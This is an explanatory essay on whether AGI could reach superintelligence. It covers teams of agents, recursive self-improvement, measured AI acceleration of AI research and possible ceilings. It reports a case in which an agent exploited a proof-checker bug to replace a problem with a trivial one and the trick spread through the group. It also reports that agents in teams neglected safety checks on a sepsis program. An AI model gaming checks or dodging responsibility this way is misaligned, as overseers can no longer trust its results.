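Whether so many AGIs would amount to a superintelligence depends on how well they work together. The largest trial so far is OpenAI's work on fluid flow. The company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that the motion of a fluid always stays smooth, and others to find a case in which it doesn't. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result, and later shared the most useful ideas from each group with the rest. The agents on the main problem exchanged 2.7 million messages before one group found the proof.

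Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The fluid flow problem's share would be about $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's estimate.

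Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about as many hours as 440 people do in a year. That is a tiny fraction of the 200,000 years of expert work in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, and the problem had been open for about 90 years. But we can't tell from the trial how much of the success came from the number of agents. OpenAI used a new model that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, replaced it with a better version during the search, and did not report how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

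The agents also built on human work. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from unpublished work he had done using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve the models.

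Agents have also formalised large proofs, which means rewriting them in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating well. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to a platform with a shared map showing what each theorem depended on and what to prove next. This suggests that better software around a model can sometimes help agents work together.

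Two months later Anthropic repeated the task without that platform, using one lead agent and 999 helpers. According to the Russian-language report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), they finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens. The lead agent spent its first ten minutes building a database for assigning tasks and sharing notes. It then postponed 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard and assigned almost everyone to ten easier ones. For the hardest part, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion, about 750 helpers split the work into a tree of 2,418 smaller tasks. The team had a head start, because Anthropic gave it a newer model and 47 supporting results from the earlier proof.

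Other teams have produced large pieces of software and mathematics. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for $20,000. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that agents at the company Axiom Math turned a reference work of about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of checked code and found many of their own tasks. In all these projects, the agents could divide the work, and a computer could check much of what they produced.

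Even on work that suits teams, a team of agents may have less of an advantage than its total results suggest. Anthropic asked 45 cooperating agents to search 15 software projects for security flaws, and they found 266 flaws. Agents that worked alone on assigned sections found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. In the sections that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The team's advantage came mostly from choosing where to look. Its agents also began to specialise and build their own tools.

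### Where teams fail

Dividing work has a mathematical limit, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can be split among n workers, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 95% of a job can be divided among agents, 1,000 agents finish it 19.6 times as fast as one, and 10,000 finish it 19.96 times as fast. Beyond that point, the owner would gain much more from running each copy faster. Anthropic encountered a similar limit in 2025, according to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*. Its team of research agents outperformed a single agent by more than 90%, but worked poorly on tasks in which every step depended on the others.

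Some teams of models are meant to cut costs rather than add ability. *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, in The Decoder, describes a strong model that plans the work and hands it to cheaper ones. On one test, this gave 96% of the strong model's performance for 46% of the cost.

Agents also interfere with one another. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. In teams running on older models, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished program fell steeply as the team grew, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping out of each other's files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the most recent model, shared files and still combined most of their work. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

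Groups can also reach worse decisions than their members would alone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, while the deciding facts were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on most models usually chose wrongly, as human committees do, and were right only 17% to 36% of the time. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, were right about 85% of the time.

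More capable models do not always make better teams. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100, and nobody else, would have cost $1,445 per patient.

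Programs built by teams of agents running on Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. For the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. The main cause was that no agent took responsibility for the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to check it for dangerous failures, and more likely to ignore a problem or leave it to another agent. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements.

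That experiment measured which goal the agents favoured, not how much they could achieve, so it is weak evidence against collective superintelligence. But it suggests that tests on a single AGI may not predict what thousands of copies would do together.

Today's AI teams are not superintelligent by DeepMind's definition, though they come closest in formal mathematics. Teams of AGIs should do better, because a system that matches the median person at most cognitive work should cooperate about as well as people do. Genewein and colleagues add that an AGI running a company could talk to every employee and so would need fewer layers of management. Millions of AGIs would therefore probably outperform any human institution at work they could divide and check, such as programming. There is little reason yet to expect the same for work that depends on original concepts or good taste.

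### What only a limit on use could stop

Extra speed, more copies, longer thinking, tools, searchable memory and teams can all be added after training. A government could prevent them only by limiting how companies run the AGIs they already have, for example by capping inference compute.

Pooled learning is a partial exception. Changing the network's weights is training, so a ban on training could stop the owner from pooling learning that way if the ban covered small runs as well as large ones. But the copies could still share notes, as the thousand agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem did through their database.

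A limit on use would have to be strict. To hold the company in the example to 1,000 copies, a government would have to keep more than 99.8% of the chips that trained the model from running it. Limiting the number of copies would not be enough, because the company could make each copy faster or let it think for longer.

Limits on each customer would be easy to get around. In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers ran agents on three ordinary personal subscriptions to its models. The agents worked together through a shared platform and formalised a major theorem about prime numbers in three days.

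## Could AGI research its own way to superintelligence?

Running an AGI faster or in more copies leaves the model itself unchanged. But its owner could also set those copies to work on building a better model. This is recursive self-improvement, and each round has three steps:

1. AI researchers think of better ways to train or run models, and test their ideas in experiments.
2. The company uses the ideas that work to build a more capable model, or to run the same model on fewer chips.
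3. The improved model takes over the research, so the next round starts with better researchers or more of them.

The rounds get shorter only if the researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.

A median person could not do AI research, so a system that only just met DeepMind's definition of AGI might not be able to either. But AI abilities are uneven, and developers have put a great deal of effort into making AI good at programming. A system might therefore automate AI research while still falling short of AGI in other ways. AI would then already be developing better AI when capability reached the level at which a government meant to hold it.

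### Software, chip design and chip production

In this loop, AIs can improve software, design better chips or help to produce more chips. Software here includes training methods, data, the structure of the network and the scaffold around it. A company can adopt a better scaffold the same day, and a better training method when it trains its next model. Better chip designs take longer to have an effect, because a factory has to make the chips first. Expanding chip production is slower still, because it means building more factories and the machines inside them, which currently takes years.

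Chip research has produced large returns in the past. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research halved the cost of computing power about seven times. For AI chips between 2006 and 2022, the estimate is about five halvings. Both estimates may be somewhat too high. The two hardware loops could therefore become powerful, but their speed would be limited by factories, which are hard to hide.

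The software loop needs no new factories, so a company could complete many rounds inside its existing data centres. This version would therefore leave governments the least time to respond. Most of the debate is about whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In practice, companies would also be buying more chips, which would speed up progress further.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

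Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two AGIs. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs eighteen. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this second pattern continued indefinitely, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months, which physical limits would prevent.

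Research gets harder in both cases. The difference is whether each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

The general model uses a number r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. One doubling of software means that the AIs can do as much research as if the company ran twice as many of them. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AIs do all the research on fixed chips, the workforce has meanwhile doubled, so each doubling takes

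2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

How long this takes also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI efficiency doubles about every six months today, and guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two. They use one month as an illustration, to allow for gains in ability as well as efficiency, and the table does the same.

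| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. If a 32-fold gain were enough, AI could get there in under a year even if progress were slowing. A 1,000-fold gain could take anywhere from about three months to most of five years, depending on r. These times all scale with the length of the first doubling, so if that took six months instead of one, 10 months would become five years.

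Progress could well be slow at first. The first AIs able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Eth and Davidson calculate that ten million such AIs would do only as much work as a few thousand people. They expect the thinking time required to fall quickly after that.

### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before anyone automates research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by the research group Epoch, which used the number of researchers in a field to measure effort. For image recognition, the central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for four other areas were:

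- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints
- 1.6 for the amount of data that AI systems need in order to learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard kind

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Scaffolds and extra training after the main run also improve models, which might double r, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

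The adjustments are the least certain part of the estimate, and without them the range for image recognition extends from below 1 to above it. Companies also had far more computing power for experiments each year, as well as more researchers. If some of the progress came from that computing power, the return to researchers alone was lower. The historical record therefore makes a software intelligence explosion plausible, but not clearly the most likely outcome.

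### Would the researchers run out of chips?

In the model above, twice as many researchers do twice as much research. But AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and if the number of chips were fixed, they would have to wait their turn to use them.

A common way to allow for this is to set research output equal to the square root of the product of labour and experiments. Doubling labour alone then raises output by only 41%, and each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r is above 2. At r = 1.4, each doubling would take 1.16 times as long as the one before, so progress that would otherwise accelerate would slow down.

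Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of software let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, output would double too, and the threshold would go back to 1. This depends on how large an experiment has to be. The same chips can run more experiments every year if researchers can test ideas on small models, but this gain disappears if they must use models close to the size of the best ones, as those models grow.

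In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can substitute for computing power. In one version of their model, researchers could do so readily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, they could not. Data from so few companies cannot show which version is right.

Training time is another obstacle. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can build only four generations a year, however clever its researchers are. But it could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of enlarging the models, and it could improve scaffolds in the meantime without training a new model.

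### The case against sustained growth

Hyperbolic growth gets faster as the thing growing gets bigger. Genewein and colleagues accept that hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued against it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad's main reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that every physical system runs into limits. Thorstad also argues that a claim this unusual needs especially good evidence.

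Rising research difficulty does not rule out acceleration, even in computer chips, the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. The number of researchers behind Moore's law has risen 18-fold since the 1970s, or about four doublings, while the number of components on a chip has doubled roughly 20 times. That gives an r of about 5, close to Davidson's estimate. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, their numbers would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

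The point about limits is correct, and Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, but they see no reason for this to happen just above the level of human researchers. An AI that could replace those researchers would probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses growing up, which suggests that much better methods are possible. However, nobody has measured where r starts to fall.

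Growth doesn't have to continue indefinitely, though, to defeat an attempt to hold capability near the AGI level. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence sets a demanding but finite threshold, so capability that levels off after ten doublings might still pass it.

A more useful objection is that growth in research capacity need not bring equal growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute gives only steady growth in ability. A 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would then raise ability by three steps. Hyperbolic growth in software could still raise ability rapidly, but much less dramatically than the table suggests.

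### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

Thorstad wrote before there was much direct evidence. By late 2026, several groups had tried to measure the loop in operation, using very different methods.

METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled comes largely from an index that combines models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

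The evaluators also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed. Outsiders may therefore learn of an acceleration months after it starts. METR suspects that one has already started inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

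The evidence that progress sped up is better than the evidence that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is a guess. A new method can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

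Figures for the amount of work AI does are even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasons that if engineers spent half their time coding, and each piece of code needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI sped up the other work as well, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

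Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it sped up research. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

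Controlled experiments on older models have found smaller effects. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later estimated that some of the same people were taking 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain may have been larger, because the study lost some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

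### What a twofold speed-up implies

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply its effect sixfold. Methods would then have to improve about 2.8 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Under the square-root rule for labour and experiments, this requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra settles on about 10 times, but stresses that the figure could be much higher or lower.

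This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. An earlier Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely for a previous Anthropic model.

A survey at OpenAI also points to a lower number. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. Someone who would find losing 40% of the team as bad as losing the agents must think the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive, since 0.6 × 1.7 is roughly 1. In a separate question, researchers said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power. People may be reluctant to give up colleagues even in a survey, and the two companies may differ, but 1.7 is far below 10.

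If METR's figure is right, an advance that used to take three years would take 18 months, seriously cutting the time available to write a treaty. But the figure does not show that r is above 1, because progress can speed up just from AIs taking over more of the tasks. Once AIs do all of them, that source of acceleration ends, and r determines what happens next.

### How soon could the loop close?

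ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarising METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace could increase further by default. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

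Some forecasters extrapolate these trends. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its forecasts on 10 November 2026. The forecasters who wrote the update all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. On these forecasts, something close to superintelligence might follow automated research by only months. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, said in Omni's article *Ny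 AI-rapport väcker skräck* that he fears humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

These forecasts do not independently confirm METR's finding. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so if that estimate is too high, the forecast is probably too early. Naam argues that data from real work suggest slower progress. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Training AI to choose a research direction is also harder than training it to program, because nobody can quickly check whether the choice was good.

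### A new kind of AI on a single chip

All of these estimates assume that superintelligence will come from today's language models. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different and much more efficient learning algorithm will (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025).

Byrnes infers, mainly from the human brain, that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design has to fit into a small genome that differs little from a chimpanzee's. Yet people learned to farm, do science and build rockets with that same brain design.

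Byrnes guesses that a system built on this core could reach human level, at human speed, on something like one gaming graphics card. That hardware would also be enough to train it, using about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work, or at most three years for a team of ten. *AI 2027*, by contrast, assumed millions of person-years for the same gap.

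This route doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, so a low value of r would not block it. It could also leave almost no time to hold capability at the AGI level. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and that monitoring large data centres would help only slightly.

Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered, because simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem nobody had solved despite a large prize. AI agents have since solved another prize problem, about fluid flow. This supports the idea that old problems can be solved suddenly, but it is evidence against Byrnes's prediction that language models will be no more than a useful tool in the search for the new method. If language models can find the method themselves, the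 software loop would lead to the new paradigm, and the two would no longer be separate routes to superintelligence.

The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that people or AIs will find it soon, or that the step from human level to superintelligence would be small. Byrnes's figures for computing power and labour are personal guesses, and he thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. But if the guesses are even roughly right, the important work is happening in small experiments and published papers, which Byrnes considers almost impossible to regulate. Campaigns against language models could even help researchers who want to replace those models, by letting the researchers present their own work as the safer choice.

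## Could progress stall near the human level without anyone stopping it?

A company might build an AGI and then fail to get much further, even if the law allowed it. It could run out of training text, money or electricity. Models that learn from human writing might also be unable to go beyond human ideas. Genewein and colleagues examine these obstacles and leave open whether each would stop progress or only slow it.

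### A shortage of text

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and larger models need more text. Models are growing faster than the supply of text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models can write as much new text as developers need, but when researchers simply trained each model on the output of the previous one, performance levelled off and sometimes got worse.

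A more careful method is to have a model use extra computation on each problem, keep only its best answers, and train the next model on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way. Its neural network guided a search for good moves and was then trained to predict the results, which improved the next search. Developers can also train language models on tasks that a computer generates and scores. Text prediction has been the part of development that uses the most computing power, but this kind of training has begun to match and even overtake it.

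The shortage of text therefore probably won't stop progress in programming or mathematics, where computers can check answers. It could still limit progress in subjects like diplomacy, where they can't.

### Grading work that people cannot do

Training pushes a model toward whatever earns a high score. If the scoring has a flaw, a more capable model is more likely to find it. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. When the work became difficult, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents pointed out the cheating and tried to alert the organisers, but had no way to stop it.

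General ability is much harder to score than a proof. Testing a system directly against DeepMind's definition of ASI would require employing tens of thousands of experts for ten years. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a practical alternative "the evaluation problem" and think it could seriously slow progress.

But people can sometimes judge a result they could not have produced. For example, a person can see that a chess engine won without understanding its moves. Genewein and colleagues suggest judging AIs by contests between them, tests they write for one another, and real scientific problems. Success on scientific problems is rare and slow to appear, so these problems give developers little to train on. Nobody has yet turned any of these ideas into a measure of general ability above the human level.

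### Concepts that nobody has written down

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposes a limit called the abstraction barrier, which better scoring might not remove. Under this hypothesis, an AI trained mainly on human writing can recombine the concepts in it but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Lerchner argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that connecting symbols to the physical world requires a being that experiences that world. An AI with this limit could be much faster than any person and remember far more, but would still depend on human concepts.

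Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The model would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. It seems highly unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, let alone quantum mechanics.

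No single person could have done that either. In the more than two centuries between Newton's *Principia* and general relativity, many people invented new mathematics, built instruments and made measurements. The thought experiment compares one model that cannot do experiments with a civilisation that can. It would be fairer to compare that civilisation with a community of AIs that had laboratories and plenty of time.

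In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a narrower argument from Einstein's work. Induction finds general rules in many examples, but Einstein had very few relevant observations. Deduction derives conclusions from premises, so it cannot supply the premises. Einstein therefore needed abduction, a third kind of reasoning that proposes a new explanation. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have worked out Einstein's theory from its premises but could not have come up with those premises.

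This shows that science needs abduction, but not that language models can't do it. A model that guesses why a program crashed is already reasoning from an odd result to a possible cause, and Einstein's leap may differ from that only in degree.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI faces a barrier to making scientific discoveries. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. But *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports a system that recovered textbook concepts and equations from data. That is evidence against a barrier, though *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that rediscovery doesn't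 establish creativity, because knowledge of the answer may have shaped the test.

Another experiment tried to separate judgment from memory. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a fairly small model had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation like Einstein's. It chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when it could see the names, but in only 48% when the researchers disguised them, no better than guessing. It still got Einstein's own case right every time.

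### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that an AI that passed would be AGI. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test describes superintelligence, because Einstein was so exceptional.

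Musk has a point under the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, since the median person would fail the test. An AI could also fail it and still be an AGI, or even outperform experts in most fields. A pass would be more informative than a failure, because it would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier.

Nobody can run the test properly yet. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, assembled 54 billion tokens of historical text, less than 2% of the three trillion in some modern collections. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a larger model on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, but that cutoff is too late for this test. They think they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

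The old texts also cause problems. When the team transcribed scanned pages with conventional software, errors cut the model's performance to 30% of what it achieved with human transcriptions and the same computing power. Later facts slip in too, and talkie has learned that Germany was divided after the Second World War.

The early results are poor. Zhang reports that Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it failed most of the time, and often only imitated the style of its sources. This is weak evidence about the best current models, because such a small model would be unlikely to do original physics even if it had been trained on modern textbooks.

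A model large enough to have a chance of passing the test might need more text than anyone can recover from before 1911. The test would then mainly measure how efficiently an AI learns, since Einstein needed only a tiny fraction of 54 billion tokens.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty, because no training text contains the answer. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The proof about fluid flow followed in September, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. An AI trained on human work can therefore go beyond it, at least in mathematics.

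It is less clear whether AI can also go beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework, and creating a new one. They place AI's achievements so far, including its theorems, mostly in the first two groups. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) found no example of AI inventing a new mathematical framework for physics, as Newton did with calculus. They think the critical missing skill is asking the right questions, which people had already done in the famous mathematical cases.

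The Erdős result blurs the boundary. Mullainathan calls it a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of merely searching through cases, though it built on ideas already in the literature. New frameworks may develop from many small abstractions like these.

A computer can check a proof, but testing a theory of nature requires observations. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist, points out that people already have several sophisticated theories of quantum gravity but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. Another theory from an AI would not supply that evidence.

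The historian Mark Humphries compares the state of AI in historical research with its state in mathematics 11 months earlier. 24 Kanal's *Новейшая модель OpenAI за 20 минут нашла автора загадочного альбома 1808 года* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 20 minutes to identify the artist behind an anonymous album of Canadian landscapes. The crucial clue was a footnote in a thesis about refugees from the French Revolution, and Humphries then confirmed the answer from the artist's handwritten diaries. But he does not think the model is ready for deep historical interpretation, which, unlike the artist's identity, no diary can confirm.

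### Money, electricity and time

Much of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending, which cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues cite, an industry that spent $100 billion this year would spend over $100 trillion a year within eight years, roughly the output of the world economy. Data centres also need land, water and electricity. As companies connect more chips, the chips spend more of their time moving data instead of calculating.

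Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. By the same estimates, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, compared with 11 now. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments. How soon spending levels off depends on how much money AI earns, which nobody can predict reliably.

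Some research also has to wait for physical processes. Cells take time to grow, and no computer can simulate a new organism precisely enough to replace the experiment. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, but astronomers first confirmed its prediction about the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse in 1919. An AI that had found the theory in an afternoon would still have had to wait for an eclipse to test that prediction.

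Slow experiments would not prevent an AI from doing better science than any human institution, because human experts also have to wait for results, and better researchers can choose more informative experiments and run many at once. Some teams already have robots carry out experiments that an AI has planned. Slow experiments might still prevent an AI from doing better science in the tenth of the time that DeepMind's definition suggests. They would do little to slow research on software, which mostly needs computers.

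### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to change society gradually, because companies have to turn new methods into useful products and people then have to adapt to those products. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products.

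Slow adoption would reduce the income that pays for new chips, but it doesn't limit what a laboratory can build. AI companies can use their own models for research long before other industries adapt. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* also questions the word "normal", because Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Chess may be a counterexample. Human players with computers once beat computers alone, but engines became so strong that a human partner now adds almost nothing. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar alternative definition of ASI, as a system that performs about equally well with or without help from a large group of people.

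Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about forecasting and persuasion bear most directly on whether there is a natural ceiling. They think people already predict elections and similar events nearly as accurately as the randomness of those events allows. They expect that AI will not forecast much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, and they expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

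A small calculation shows how such a ceiling could arise. Suppose that some kind of event happens 70% of the time, and nobody can tell in advance which times. A common measure of error squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecaster who always says 70% has an average error of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

How accurate a forecaster can be depends on what it knows. If 70% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 60% chance has a mean squared error of 0.22. Without evidence to tell the events apart, the best it could do is say 70% each time, which lowers the error only to 0.21. If an AI could find evidence that two thirds of the events had a 95% chance and the rest had a 20% chance, its error would be 0.085.

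For persuasion, the number of people an AI can reach may matter more than its skill. An AI no more persuasive than a good salesperson could still hold millions of conversations at once.

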